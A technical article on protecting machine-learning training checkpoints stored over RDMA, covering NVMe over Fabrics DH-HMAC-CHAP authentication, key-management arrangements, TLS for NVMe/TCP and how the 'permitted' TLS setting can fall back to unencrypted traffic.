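# Authentication and Encryption of Training Checkpoints on RDMA Storage: NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct

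## How a checkpoint travels over RDMA storage

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's weights, usually with the optimizer state needed to resume training. Training clusters write checkpoints to shared storage over a network. Many use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct are three standard storage protocols that can run over RDMA. They differ in how a machine or user proves its identity and in whether they can encrypt data in transit. These differences matter because an attacker could copy a checkpoint to steal the model's weights, or alter it to change the state from which training resumes.

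### What a checkpoint contains

Most large language models train in mixed precision. The heavy arithmetic uses 16-bit weights, which are faster to compute with and take less memory. The optimizer, usually Adam, updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because very small changes would be lost in 16 bits. Adam also keeps two 32-bit running averages for every parameter, called the first and second moments. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the 16-bit weights and 12 for the master copy and the two moments. A trillion-parameter model therefore has about 2 TB of 16-bit weights and a full checkpoint of about 14 TB. *LLMTailor* (2026) similarly reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

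The industry consortium MLCommons uses very similar sizes in its storage benchmark:

| Parameters | 16-bit weights (2 bytes each) | Full checkpoint (14 bytes each) | MLCommons benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 112 GB | 105 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 980 GB | 912 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 5.67 TB | 5.29 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 14 TB | 15 TB |

The small gaps in the first three rows almost disappear if the benchmark counts in binary gigabytes. The last row is less certain because slides from OpenSFS (2026), a Lustre user organization, list 18 TB for the same model.

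*DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer state essential for a successful restart, and according to *LLMTailor*, leaving out the moments can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. A thief doesn't need the optimizer state, because either the 16-bit weights, which make up a seventh of the checkpoint, or the 32-bit master copy is enough to run the model. Both copies must therefore be protected against theft, and the whole 14 TB checkpoint against tampering.

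Training splits the model and the optimizer state across many GPUs, and each process saves its own part, called a shard. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes write the trillion-parameter checkpoint, and each writes its shard as one or more large files.

How often checkpoints cross the storage network depends on how the cluster handles failures. MLCommons calculated one checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, based on about 20 checkpoints between failures and Meta's experience with Llama 3, where a cluster of 16,000 accelerators had 419 failures in 54 days. Actual traffic to shared storage seems to be lighter. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs on systems from the storage vendor VAST Data. The pattern suggested that training machines save often to their own drives and copy to shared storage less often, at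 50 to 200 GB/s, because the local copies survive most failures. One run with about 800 billion parameters sent a checkpoint every 40 minutes, with a median transfer time of 3.6 minutes. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is roughly 11 TB sent at 52 GB/s, 36 times a day, so an eavesdropper who misses one copy can try again about 40 minutes later.

### One save and one restore

Each end of an RDMA connection is a queue pair, identified by a 24-bit number. The pair consists of a send queue and a receive queue, where software places requests for the network card to carry out. Before a remote machine can access any memory, local software must register a specific range of it with the local network card. Registration opens that range to remote access and produces a memory key. The remote machine must present this key, along with an address and a length, every time it reads or writes there.

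NVMe over Fabrics shows the whole exchange. In its vocabulary the machine that uses storage is the host, and a controller in the storage system serves it. Suppose a host is saving one buffer full of weights. Under the RDMA transport specification of NVM Express (2023), the industry body behind NVMe, the save goes like this:

1. The host registers the buffer and obtains a memory key for it.
2. The host sends the controller a short write command, which includes the key and the buffer's position and length.
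3. The controller issues an RDMA read. The host's network card checks the key and sends the data from memory.
4. The controller sends a 16-byte response. The key then expires, either because the host invalidates it or because the response did so on arrival.

A restore begins the same way, except that the host registers an empty buffer and sends a read command. The controller uses RDMA writes to put the stored weights directly into that buffer, then sends its response.

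In NVMe over Fabrics, saving a checkpoint involves an RDMA *read* and loading one involves an RDMA *write*, because the controller starts every RDMA read and write. A host may also put a small amount of data inside the command itself, but this hardly matters for files of this size. NFS over RDMA works the same way. *Remote Direct Memory Access Transport for Remote Procedure Call Version 1* (Lever, Simpson and Talpey, 2017) defines a protocol in which the server pulls the data of a write out of the client's memory and pushes the data of a read into it.

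So the training machine opens its memory to the storage system, not the other way round. An attacker who impersonates the storage system can read any buffers the training machine registers for saving, and can choose what goes into the buffers it registers for loading. Verifying the storage system's identity is therefore as important as verifying the training machine's.

### Why ordinary encryption fits badly

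RDMA reads and writes are one-sided, meaning that one machine starts the transfer and the other machine's card completes it alone. Lever and colleagues write, "No completion is signaled on the remote peer." During a restore, the weights land in the host's memory, and the host's processor receives no notification until the response arrives. During a save, the storage server's processor requests the data, but its card fetches the payload and places it in memory. No software on either machine handles the payload packet by packet. This direct data placement gives RDMA storage most of its speed.

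TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, normally relies on the sender's processor to encrypt each piece of data before it leaves and the receiver's processor to check and decrypt it before the application can use it. RDMA leaves out this handling by the processor and places arriving data directly in its final buffer, so encrypted or altered data gets there before the processor can decrypt or check it. Software can still encrypt into a temporary buffer before sending and decrypt out of another after receiving, but this brings back the extra copying and processor time that RDMA avoids.

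SMB Direct shows that encryption can work over RDMA, but that it has to be designed for RDMA. Before Windows Server 2022, according to Microsoft, turning on SMB encryption disabled direct data placement and made RDMA as slow as TCP. Newer versions encrypt the data before placement, and Microsoft describes the remaining slowdown as relatively minor.

RDMA's own checks do not replace authentication and encryption. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network card handles an incoming packet. The card verifies the checksums, looks up the connection by its queue pair number and the sender's address, and compares the packet's sequence number with the one it expects. For a one-sided request, it also checks the memory key. These checks keep well-behaved programs out of each other's memory, but they involve no cryptography. The numbers travel in readable headers,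 and the checksums catch transmission errors but not deliberate changes, since an attacker can compute new ones. The paper counts the lack of secure channels among the main reasons for RDMA's security weaknesses.

### Blocks and files

NVMe over Fabrics exports a volume as raw, numbered blocks. The host uses the volume like a local drive and puts its own file system on it. The storage system has no record of which blocks belong to a checkpoint or which user owns it. It can restrict which hosts use a volume, but only the host's operating system can enforce finer access control. Anyone who gains block access to the volume can read all of it, whatever the file permissions are.

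NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct export files. The file system is on the server, which stores names, owners and permissions and can apply them to each request. This allows much finer control, provided the server can reliably identify the user making the request. If it accepts the identity sent by the client without verifying it, the permissions protect the files only when the client is trustworthy.

### Where AI clusters use each protocol

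NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, part of a reference design from April 2026, divides a cluster's storage in two. Training data is stored on a fast shared file system, which NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* also sizes for checkpoints. The machines reach this file system by RDMA over InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is a separate type of network, and RoCEv2 carries the same transport over Ethernet and IP. Home directories and logs are stored on slower storage, which the machines reach by NFS over a management network. Such a cluster may well have two NFS services with different settings, and perhaps only one of them carries checkpoints.

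NFS over RDMA is the most visible of the three protocols for carrying checkpoints. In a January design guide from NetApp (2026), NVIDIA's DGX machines mount the fast storage using NFS over RDMA on a RoCE network. Everpure, another storage vendor, advertises NFS over RDMA for the same family of clusters, and NVIDIA lists VAST's NFS among the products that can move data directly between storage and GPU memory.

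NVMe over Fabrics tends to be less visible. NVIDIA lists it as a remote drive with the Linux file system ext4 on top. That suits one machine's private storage better than a checkpoint that a thousand processes write together, because several machines cannot safely write to the same ext4 volume. Block storage can also sit beneath another file system, as in a NetApp design that runs BeeGFS on top of NVMe storage arrays. The training machines access the file system, and only its servers access the blocks. The connection between servers and arrays still carries every checkpoint, so it needs the same scrutiny. NVIDIA also suggests using the NVMe drives inside the training machines for temporary checkpoints, which cross no storage network until the machine copies them to shared storage.

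Vendor documentation suggests that SMB Direct is rare in AI training clusters, though it doesn't count installed systems. Microsoft names Hyper-V virtual machines and SQL Server databases as workloads for SMB Direct. NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GPUDirect Storage* restricts the direct path between storage and GPU memory to Linux and rules out Windows. AI storage that offers SMB seems to do so for getting data in and out. IBM (2026), for example, mentions it alongside NFS and the object protocol S3 for acquiring and sharing results. SMB Direct still matters to anyone who keeps or copies checkpoints on Windows file servers.

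Many large clusters use none of these three protocols for checkpoints. They use parallel file systems with their own client software, such as Lustre (including DDN's EXAScaler), IBM Storage Scale, WekaFS and BeeGFS. Security settings for NFS or SMB do not apply to those clients. For example, IBM has DGX machines use the Storage Scale client and offers NFS and SMB to outside users through optional extra servers. An administrator could fully secure NFS there without changing the security of the path that checkpoints take.

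### Four protections and three attackers

A storage protocol can offer up to four protections. Host authentication proves which machine is connecting. User authentication proves which user is making a request, and it applies only to file storage because file servers distinguish between users and block servers don't. Integrity protection lets the receiver detect whether anyone changed a message in transit, which requires a checksum made with a secret key. Confidentiality prevents anyone who copies the traffic from reading it. A secure channel provides both integrity and confidentiality for every message on a connection.

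A system can have one of these protections without another. A host can prove its identity with strong cryptography at the start of a connection and then send 14 TB of weights unencrypted. A secure channel ends at the storage server, which receives the checkpoint in readable form unless the training machine encrypted it before sending.

The protections a store needs depend on where the attacker is. The simplest case is a machine that can reach the storage over the network but has no right to use it, perhaps a forgotten test server or a compromised machine in the same part of the network. Host authentication is the relevant protection. Without it, the storage can identify a machine by little more than its network address or the name it gives, and an attacker may be able to copy both.

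An unprivileged user on a machine that already uses the storage is harder to defend against, because the machine passes host authentication. The attacker may be a member of another team or someone who has stolen that person's password. Teams normally share clusters, and NVIDIA's design supports several teams on one cluster, though not separate tenants. User authentication can limit what this attacker gets from a file server. With block storage, only the host's operating system restricts the attacker, and Taranov and colleagues found that RDMA could let a local user bypass it. Encryption between the two machines did not help in their model, because the attacker's packets went through the same encrypted link as everyone else's.

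The remaining attacker can read or alter traffic in transit, for instance from a compromised switch. Encryption prevents the reading, and integrity checks detect the changes. A weaker attacker, which Taranov and colleagues call the remote administrator, has full control of another machine on the network. This attacker cannot see the victim's traffic but can forge packets and inject them into the victim's connection. Authenticating the hosts at the start of the connection does not stop this, because the forged packets arrive after that check. Stopping them requires an integrity check on every packet or message.

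## Authenticating machines in NVMe over Fabrics

NVMe over Fabrics lets machines authenticate each other but doesn't require it. Without authentication, a storage system decides whether to admit a machine based on a name that the machine itself supplies. The standard's authentication protocol is DH-HMAC-CHAP, in which a machine proves that it holds a secret key without sending the key. NVM Express designed the protocol for any network that carries NVMe, including RDMA, but at least one major Linux vendor supports it only over TCP.

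### Access by name

The standard calls a storage system a subsystem. Every host and subsystem has an NVMe Qualified Name (NQN), a line of text that often contains a random identifier. A host opens a connection by sending a Connect command with its own NQN and the NQN of the subsystem it wants. The NVM Express Base Specification (2024) requires the controller to refuse a host that the subsystem does not allow, and the storage administrator decides which hosts are allowed.

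Linux can act as a subsystem, and Oracle's guide to NVMe authentication on Linux shows how to admit either any host or only hosts whose NQNs are on a list. With the first setting, any machine that can reach the storage port can open the volume. The list is better, but it works only if every machine sends its own NQN. Linux keeps the NQN in a text file on the host, and the host's software can send a different one. The NQN also crosses the network in readable form unless the connection is encrypted. Even if the NQN contains a random identifier that is hard to guess, an attacker can easily copy it from a log, a configuration file or captured traffic.

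DeSanti (2021) points out in *Securing an NVMe-oF IP Fabric* that access control of this kind "does not prevent impersonation." The list is still necessary once authentication is on, because authentication proves which host is connecting, while the list determines whether that host may use the subsystem.

### The exchange, message by message

DH-HMAC-CHAP extends the Challenge Handshake Authentication Protocol (CHAP), which the older network storage protocol iSCSI uses. One side sends a random number as a challenge, and the other returns a value that only someone with the right key could have calculated from it. The calculation method, HMAC, uses a hash function to combine a key and a text into a short, fixed-length value. An optional Diffie-Hellman (DH) exchange protects weak keys from eavesdroppers.

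In the Base Specification, the exchange begins with the answer to the Connect command:

1. The controller sends a Connect response in which one bit demands authentication. A second bit demands authentication followed by a secure channel. Until the host has passed, the controller must reject everything except Connect and the two commands that carry authentication messages.
2. The host sends Negotiate, which lists the hash functions and Diffie-Hellman groups it can use. The message also contains a transaction number and states whether the host wants to set up TLS afterwards.
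3. The controller sends Challenge, with its choice from those lists, a sequence number and a random challenge of 32 to 64 bytes.
4. The host sends Reply, with the response it has calculated from the challenge and its key. If it wants the subsystem to prove its identity too, it adds a challenge of its own.
5. The controller calculates the response it expects and compares the two. If they match, it sends Success1, which also answers the host's challenge if there was one. If they differ, it sends a failure message and disconnects.
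6. The host checks the controller's answer and sends Success2. This step takes place only when both sides authenticate.

After the Connect response, the host sends all its authentication messages with one NVMe command, Authentication Send, and fetches all the controller's with another, Authentication Receive. The exchange therefore only requires the network to carry NVMe commands.

A host usually opens one queue for administration and several for data, each on its own connection, and the controller can require authentication on every queue. In Hannes Reinecke's Linux implementation, the host authenticates on the administration queue first and then on each data queue in turn. Reinecke's *nvme-tcp: request secure channel concatenation* skips authentication on the data queues only when the host requests TLS to follow authentication.

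### What the response proves

NVM Express defines the host's response, R1, as follows. The sign || means that one item follows directly after another.

R1 = HMAC(Kh, Ca1 || S1 || T_ID || SC_C || "HostHost" || NQNh || 00h || NQNc)

Each input rules out a different trick:

| Input | What it is | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Kh | The host's secret key | A correct answer from a machine without the key |
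| Ca1 | The controller's challenge, combined with the Diffie-Hellman result if there is one | Replaying an old response |
| S1 | A sequence number that rises with each use | Replaying an old response if a challenge ever repeats |
| T_ID | The number of this transaction | Mixing messages from two exchanges |
| SC_C | Whether the host asked for TLS afterwards | Removing that request unnoticed |
| "HostHost" | Fixed text that marks a host's response | Passing off a host's response as a controller's |
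| NQNh | The host's name | Using the response under another host's name |
| 00h | A zero byte between the names | Two different pairs of names producing the same text |
| NQNc | The subsystem's name | Forwarding the response to a different subsystem |

The formula omits the Negotiate message's lists of hash functions and Diffie-Hellman groups, so an attacker in the path can shorten the lists and the response will still be correct. NVM Express warns that an active attacker could force the two sides to go without Diffie-Hellman. *Navigating NVMe-oF Authentication* (Chawdhary and Dani, 2025), a talk at a Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA) conference, presents tampering with Negotiate as something the protocol detects, which is true for the transaction number and the TLS request but not for the Diffie-Hellman groups.

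### The Diffie-Hellman option

Without Diffie-Hellman, an eavesdropper sees every input to R1 except the key, and can then try candidate keys offline until one produces the R1 that the host sent. This works only if the key is guessable, for example because it is based on a password.

Diffie-Hellman hides one more input. Both sides know a large prime number p and a base g. The controller picks a secret number x and sends g^x mod p, the remainder when p divides g^x. The host picks y and sends g^y mod p. Each side can now calculate g^xy mod p, but someone who has seen only the two messages cannot feasibly do so with the group sizes in use. The two sides hash this shared value and use the result as an HMAC key:

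Ca1 = HMAC(H(g^xy mod p), C1)

Here C1 is the random challenge and H is the hash function. If the two sides skip Diffie-Hellman, Ca1 is C1. An eavesdropper who doesn't know g^xy mod p cannot calculate Ca1, and so cannot test guesses.

Diffie-Hellman does not stop a machine posing as the controller from guessing the secret. That machine takes part in the exchange, so it knows the shared value and can test guesses against the host's Reply. Only a strong secret protects against this. The specification provides for random secrets of 32, 48 or 64 bytes, which are infeasible to guess even without Diffie-Hellman. The Linux tool generates a random secret unless the administrator supplies a value.

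Every implementation must have a setting that makes Diffie-Hellman compulsory, and turning it on prevents the forced downgrade. Defaults vary, and Oracle's documentation says that a Linux subsystem does not use Diffie-Hellman unless configured to. The subsystem software in SPDK, an open-source kit for building fast storage, selects the strongest group that its settings and the host both allow, according to a documentation change by Sztyber. An administrator whose keys are random loses little by accepting the Linux default, but should change it if people may have typed in keys by hand.

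### Making the storage prove itself

In one-way authentication, the host proves its identity to the subsystem but does not verify the subsystem's identity, so a training machine could still give an impostor access to its memory.

Two-way authentication is also optional. To request it, the host adds a challenge, C2, to its Reply. The controller answers with R2, which has the same structure as R1 but uses the subsystem's own key, the word "Controller" and the two names in reverse order. The controller disconnects if C2 matches C1. On Linux, two-way authentication requires a second key in the settings of both machines.

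An impostor controller might be able to avoid authentication by not requiring it. According to Oracle, the Linux host driver runs the protocol when the Connect response requires it, and Reinecke's code for opening the administration queue has the same condition. A host configured with a subsystem key would be safe only if it refused to continue without authentication, so anyone relying on two-way authentication should test the host against a subsystem that doesn't require it.

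### What stays unprotected after the exchange

DH-HMAC-CHAP authenticates a connection once, when it opens. After that, the controller accepts any command that is valid for the queue, and neither the commands nor the data depend on the key.

An attacker who controls a switch can relay the authentication messages unchanged, let the two real machines authenticate each other, and then read or alter the traffic that follows. Chawdhary and Dani list man-in-the-middle attacks among the threats the protocol solves, but it stops only those that change the authentication exchange itself.

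The host may repeat the exchange at any time, and the connection ends if the repeat fails. Repeating the exchange is useful after an administrator replaces a key, but it does not detect changes to the traffic between exchanges.

Over TCP, the two sides can derive a TLS key from the Diffie-Hellman result, so that the same machines that authenticated also encrypt the connection. The specification defines this step only for TCP. Over RDMA, the two sides still end the exchange with a shared secret, but the protocol does not use it further.

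Authentication also identifies only the machine, and an administrator of that machine can read its key. Red Hat's instructions for automatic logins put the key in a configuration file, and Oracle notes that Linux also exposes it in a system file while the machine is connected.

### The delay when connecting

Diffie-Hellman calculations take much longer with larger groups, and NVM Express defines groups of 2,048 to 8,192 bits. Vladislav Bolkhovitin, who worked on this part of the specification, recalled that a prototype took about 30 milliseconds per connection with the 4,096-bit group and a few hundred milliseconds with the 8,192-bit group. These figures come from a discussion of Reinecke (2021), *nvme: In-band authentication support*, the first set of Linux patches.

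This hardly matters for one connection, but a host may open a connection for each processor core, and Linux opened them one after another. With 128 cores, the 4,096-bit group would add almost 4 seconds for each subsystem. Bolkhovitin thought the 8,192-bit group might add more than 10 seconds, and at 200 milliseconds per connection it would add about 26. A host that connects to eight subsystems in turn would wait half a minute even with the 4,096-bit group.

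Bolkhovitin's solution was to reuse the Diffie-Hellman values for up to 10 seconds, so that only the first connection in a batch requires the calculation. The specification permits this because each connection still gets a new random challenge. Reinecke confirmed that the calculations were slow and agreed to add the reuse. The figures are recollections from an old prototype, so at best they indicate the rough scale. The delay occurs when a host connects or reconnects and does not affect how fast a checkpoint is saved.

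### Whether it works over RDMA

The Base Specification allows NVMe authentication over RDMA. It describes the authentication protocol for all of NVMe over Fabrics, and only the follow-up with TLS is restricted to TCP. It also discusses a host that uses iWARP, a form of RDMA that runs over TCP, with IPsec encrypting the packets. That host identifies itself to IPsec by a network name or address, and to NVMe authentication by its NQN. These rules come from revision 2.0e. NVM Express has since reached revision 2.3, as StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2025* (2025) reported. The protocol was still in revision 2.2, which the Linux source file *fabrics cmd auth* cites for the Reply message.

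In the first version of the Linux patch, which Müller (2021) reviewed on a kernel mailing list, the authentication option required the TCP driver, and its help text described the feature as authentication for NVMe over TCP. Sagi Grimberg, another reviewer, argued that authentication was useful on its own and that the developers should not tie it to TCP and TLS. A later version dropped the requirement and the mention of TCP. The option now depends only on the NVMe core, which all the network drivers share. On the subsystem side, the authentication code is in the part of Linux that handles commands from any network.

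SPDK has a similar design. Its authentication code is in the general NVMe over Fabrics library (SPDK, 2024), and Sztyber's documentation mentions no restriction on the type of network. The same documentation describes TLS as an experimental feature of TCP connections.

Red Hat, however, supports authentication only over TCP. *Configuring NVMe over fabrics using NVMe/TCP*, part of the manual for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, describes it as unavailable over RDMA and Fibre Channel, and the manual for version 10 has the same restriction. Neither manual gives a reason. Since the option in the public kernel no longer requires TCP, the restriction may reflect what Red Hat tests and supports more than what the code can do.

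Code that doesn't depend on TCP is still weaker evidence than a successful test over RDMA, and the examples from Oracle and SPDK and the experiments by Chawdhary and Dani all use TCP. The standard allows DH-HMAC-CHAP over RDMA, and the open-source code appears to allow it too, but anyone using it on Red Hat Enterprise Linux would do so without the vendor's support.

The storage system must also support DH-HMAC-CHAP. Red Hat does not support Linux as a subsystem and refers customers to their storage manufacturer. An array that supports DH-HMAC-CHAP may offer it only on TCP ports, so the buyer needs written confirmation that covers the RDMA ports of that model and software version. Oracle's example includes a simple check that a subsystem requiring authentication refuses a host that connects without a key.

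### Keys for 64 hosts and 8 subsystems

A machine can check a response only if it has the key used to compute that response or can query another system that does. This makes key management the hardest part of running DH-HMAC-CHAP. For example, a cluster might have 64 hosts that each use 8 subsystems. The hosts could be training machines with private volumes or the file servers of a parallel file system.

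The simplest arrangement that looks safe gives each machine one key, which makes 64 host keys, plus 8 subsystem keys for two-way authentication. But every subsystem must store all 64 host keys to authenticate the hosts. Chawdhary and Dani show that an attacker who takes over one subsystem can therefore impersonate any host to all the other subsystems.

Two-way authentication creates the same problem in the other direction. *Scaling NVMe over IP Fabric Security* (DeSanti, 2022) describes a provisioning scheme in which each host stores the keys of all the subsystems it checks. With those keys, an attacker who takes over one training machine could pose as any of the 8 subsystems to the other 63 hosts. NVMe over Fabrics has only DH-HMAC-CHAP for authentication, whereas Fibre Channel, an older kind of storage network, has a certificate-based protocol that lets a machine check an identity without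 holding the secret behind it.

If each pair of machines has a separate key, the keys from a captured subsystem are valid only at that subsystem, which the attacker already controls. The cluster then needs 64 × 8 = 512 keys to authenticate the hosts and another 512 to authenticate the subsystems, because each key works in only one direction. Adding a host requires new keys on 8 subsystems, and adding a subsystem requires new keys on 64 hosts. NVM Express recommends that hosts and subsystems support separate keys for each partner, and SPDK supports them.

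The third arrangement stores the keys on a central server, the Authentication Verification Entity (AVE), while each machine holds only its own. When a host replies to a challenge, the controller sends the AVE the response and the other inputs to the formula. The AVE looks up the host's key, repeats the calculation and reports whether the response is correct. A host can check a subsystem in the same way. The controller sends the combined value Ca1 instead of the Diffie-Hellman secret, which avoids exposing the secret to the AVE.

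With an AVE, the cluster needs 64 + 8 = 72 authentication keys. DeSanti's design adds 72 pre-shared keys, one for each machine's TLS connection to the AVE. These connections can use TLS even though it isn't available for NVMe over RDMA, because they are separate from the ones that carry checkpoints.

| Arrangement | Keys, one-way | Keys, two-way | What an attacker gains from the keys on one subsystem |
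|---|---|---|---|
| One key per machine | 64 | 72 | Can impersonate all 64 hosts to every subsystem |
| One key per pair | 512 | 1,024 | Can impersonate hosts only to the captured subsystem |
| AVE | 64, plus 8 for access to the AVE | 72, plus 72 for access to the AVE | Holds no host keys |

The AVE makes it much easier to add machines, since the administrator only sets up the new machine and adds one record to the AVE. It also keeps every key in one place, so an attacker who broke into it could impersonate every host and subsystem. TLS, which Chawdhary and Dani give as the reason the AVE is secure, protects only the connections to it. If the AVE failed, the machines that depend on it could not authenticate new connections, and a cluster restarting after a power cut would need the AVE running before it could load a checkpoint.

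NVM Express ratified the design in the year before an August 2023 industry conference, according to *What's New* (Allison, 2023). Adoption seems slower. In September 2025, Chawdhary and Dani recommended moving to an AVE but were still only considering whether to evaluate one, so their recommendation is based on the design, not a trial.

### The SNIA experiments

Chawdhary and Dani tested the first two arrangements, over TCP. In one experiment, host 1 connected to a subsystem with its key. Host 2 then connected with a copy of that key and a manually set NQN, apparently host 1's. Chawdhary and Dani's slides list this as a case that should have failed.

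The result shows what a leaked key can do, but it reveals no flaw in the calculation, since the subsystem accepts any machine with host 1's name and key as host 1. With a separate key for each subsystem, host 2 could still have impersonated host 1 by copying the right key, but only on one subsystem.

The specification has an option that ties a key to a machine's name. The administrator distributes a secret, and each machine calculates its key as HMAC(secret, NQN || "NVMe-over-Fabrics"), so machines with the same secret but different names have different keys. The experiment used a secret marked for use without this step, but the step would not have stopped someone who stole the secret, because they could do the same calculation with the victim's name. NVM Express also recommends that software warn the administrator when one key belongs to more than one NQN, which would catch careless reuse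 but not theft.

The other experiment tested automated discovery, in which a host asks a discovery service for a list of subsystems and connects to them without an administrator naming each one. This worked consistently with one key per host, but with a separate key for each pair of host and subsystem, it failed to find more than one subsystem. The slides give no cause, software version or number of machines. Perhaps the discovery software offered the same key to every subsystem, and only one accepted it.

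Using a separate key for each pair of host and subsystem limits the damage from a stolen key, but it is also the arrangement that broke automated discovery. For 8 subsystems, a tolerable workaround is to have a configuration tool generate the keys and give every host an explicit list of 8 connections, with the right key for each. Operators who would rather keep automated discovery should first test it with at least two subsystems that expect different keys.

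## Encrypting NVMe traffic with TLS, and why RDMA lacks it

NVMe over Fabrics defines one secure channel, TLS, which works only over TCP. TLS protects the commands and data sent after authentication, which DH-HMAC-CHAP leaves exposed. NVM Express has published no equivalent for RDMA, so an operator who wants encryption must either give up RDMA or encrypt the traffic outside NVMe.

### How an encrypted connection opens

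The TCP Transport Specification from NVM Express (2024) makes TLS optional and recommends version 1.3. A host that uses TLS opens a connection like this:

1. The host and the controller open an ordinary TCP connection.
2. They carry out the TLS handshake, in which each proves that it holds the same secret and both derive new encryption keys.
3. They exchange connection settings, such as how to align data.
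4. The host sends the Connect command with its own NQN and the subsystem's.

TLS encrypts everything from step 3 onward. The host repeats these steps for every queue.

NVMe/TCP uses a pre-shared key (PSK), a secret that both machines hold before the handshake starts, instead of the certificate that a web server normally uses to prove its identity. In *NVMe over Fabrics Security Update*, DeSanti (2023) gives two reasons: a certificate for NVMe should contain an NQN, which requires a new certificate format, and the industry would have to decide who issues and revokes such certificates. NVM Express chose to wait and learn from similar work on PCIe, the connection between a computer and its drives.

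Because both machines must prove that they hold the PSK, TLS also protects the host against an impostor storage system. DeSanti recommends a separate PSK for each pair of machines, so the cluster of 64 hosts and 8 subsystems would need 512 PSKs. That is half as many keys as two-way DH-HMAC-CHAP with separate keys would need, because one PSK works in both directions.

Products that support TLS must be able to combine the PSK with a new Diffie-Hellman exchange for each connection. With this exchange, someone who records a checkpoint in transit and later steals the PSK still cannot decrypt the recording. Products may also offer a PSK-only mode, which lacks this protection, but they must let administrators turn it off.

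NVMe/TCP also has optional header and data digests. These are checksums without a secret key, so they don't replace TLS.

### How the machines choose a key

A machine may hold many PSKs, so the host's first TLS message contains an identity for the one it wants to use. Revision 1.1 of the specification builds the identity from these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NVMe | Fixed text |
| 1 | TLS 1.3, with a digest in the identity |
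| R or G | Whether an administrator configured the key (R) or an authentication exchange generated it (G) |
| 01 or 02 | The hash function: SHA-256 or SHA-384 |
| NQNh | The host's name |
| NQNc | The subsystem's name |
| Digest | A value calculated from the key and both names |

The digest distinguishes two keys that belong to the same pair of machines. NVM Express defines it as follows, where Base64 turns the result into printable text:

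digest = Base64(HMAC(PSK, NQNh || " " || NQNc || " " || "NVMe-over-Fabrics"))

TLS does not use this PSK directly. Both machines first derive another key from it with HKDF, a standard function for turning one secret into others:

PRK = HKDF-Extract(0, PSK)

TLS PSK = HKDF-Expand-Label(PRK, "nvme-tls-psk", hash || " " || digest, L)

Here hash is the two-digit code from the identity, and L is 32 bytes for SHA-256 or 48 for SHA-384.

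The first TLS message is not encrypted, so an eavesdropper can read both NQNs and test guesses at the PSK against the digest. As with DH-HMAC-CHAP secrets, a random PSK is safe from such guessing.

After the handshake, the controller compares the names in the Connect command with those in the identity and rejects the command if either differs. A host that holds only its own PSK therefore cannot connect under another host's name.

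### Generating the key during authentication

DH-HMAC-CHAP can generate the PSK, so the administrator doesn't have to distribute one for every pair. An attacker who only relays the authentication messages doesn't learn the Diffie-Hellman result used to derive the PSK, so they cannot join or decrypt the TLS connection. With an AVE, the example cluster needs 72 authentication secrets, plus the keys for reaching the AVE, instead of 512 PSKs.

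This method requires Diffie-Hellman, and the controller returns an error if a host tries to generate a PSK without it. An administrator must therefore turn on Diffie-Hellman for a Linux subsystem.

In the first design, the host opened a TCP connection without encryption, authenticated, and then started TLS on the same connection. DeSanti recounts that a developer of an early implementation asked what to do with NVMe commands that arrived during the TLS handshake. The designers had not expected any. These commands were a problem because they had arrived unencrypted on a connection that was about to become secure.

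If the controller discarded the commands, the host could wait for responses that never came. If it processed them, it would accept commands that TLS had not protected and that an attacker in the path could have inserted. DeSanti notes that email servers have had the same weakness when they switch to TLS mid-connection.

NVM Express fixed this with TP 8018, where TP stands for technical proposal, its term for a numbered change to the specifications. The host now uses a second connection:

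1. The host opens an unencrypted TCP connection, sends Connect and authenticates, which generates the PSK.
2. Both machines close that connection and discard anything left on it.
3. The host opens a new TCP connection and immediately starts TLS with the PSK.
4. The host sends Connect again, now encrypted, to set up the administration queue.
5. The host opens a TLS connection for each data queue with the same PSK.

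A stray command from step 1 cannot reach the new connection, because software handles the two connections separately. If unencrypted data arrives on the new connection during or after the handshake, the receiver closes the connection without processing the data.

TP 8018 also settled how many queues could share a generated PSK. Under the old rules, some implementations could generate one for each queue and others one for each controller, but every generated PSK between two machines had the same identity. Now only the admin queue generates a PSK, and the digest gives each PSK a different identity. The list of changes in NVM Express (2024) marks the old identity format as obsolete. The old and new methods derive different TLS keys, so a host that supports only the old method cannot connect to a subsystem that supports only the new one.

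NVM Express recommends replacing a generated PSK periodically, for example every hour, by authenticating again over the encrypted administration queue. Open connections keep their existing encryption keys. If an administrator has configured a PSK for a pair of machines, that pair must use it instead of a generated one.

### When "permitted" means unencrypted

TP 8025 defines three settings for TLS: disabled, permitted and required. Each host and subsystem has its own setting, and a host normally learns what a subsystem supports from its discovery entry, a record that lists the subsystem's address and connection options. If that entry is accurate, the settings combine as follows:

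| Host setting | Subsystem disabled | Subsystem permitted | Subsystem required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | No connection |
| Permitted | Unencrypted | TLS, but may fall back to unencrypted | TLS |
| Required | No connection | TLS | TLS |

The middle cell is the dangerous one. The host tries TLS first because the discovery entry lists it. If the handshake fails, the host may connect again without TLS, unless the entry marks a secure channel as required. A subsystem set to "permitted" accepts that connection. A wrong PSK can cause the failure, as can an attacker in the path who blocks the handshake. Checkpoints would then cross the network unencrypted, even though both machines support TLS and have it turned on.

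A host without a discovery entry has even more freedom under "permitted," since it may connect with or without TLS from the start.

Setting only the subsystem to required protects its volumes, because the subsystem then closes any connection that doesn't begin with TLS. However, a host set to permitted could still save a checkpoint to an impostor over an unencrypted connection. A discovery entry that marks TLS as required prevents this only if the host got the entry from a source it can trust, so setting both machines to required is safer.

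Not every product has to offer that setting, because the specification only requires a product with TLS to support at least one of the three. The administrator may also be unable to change the setting. A buyer should ask whether both the host software and the storage system can refuse unencrypted connections.

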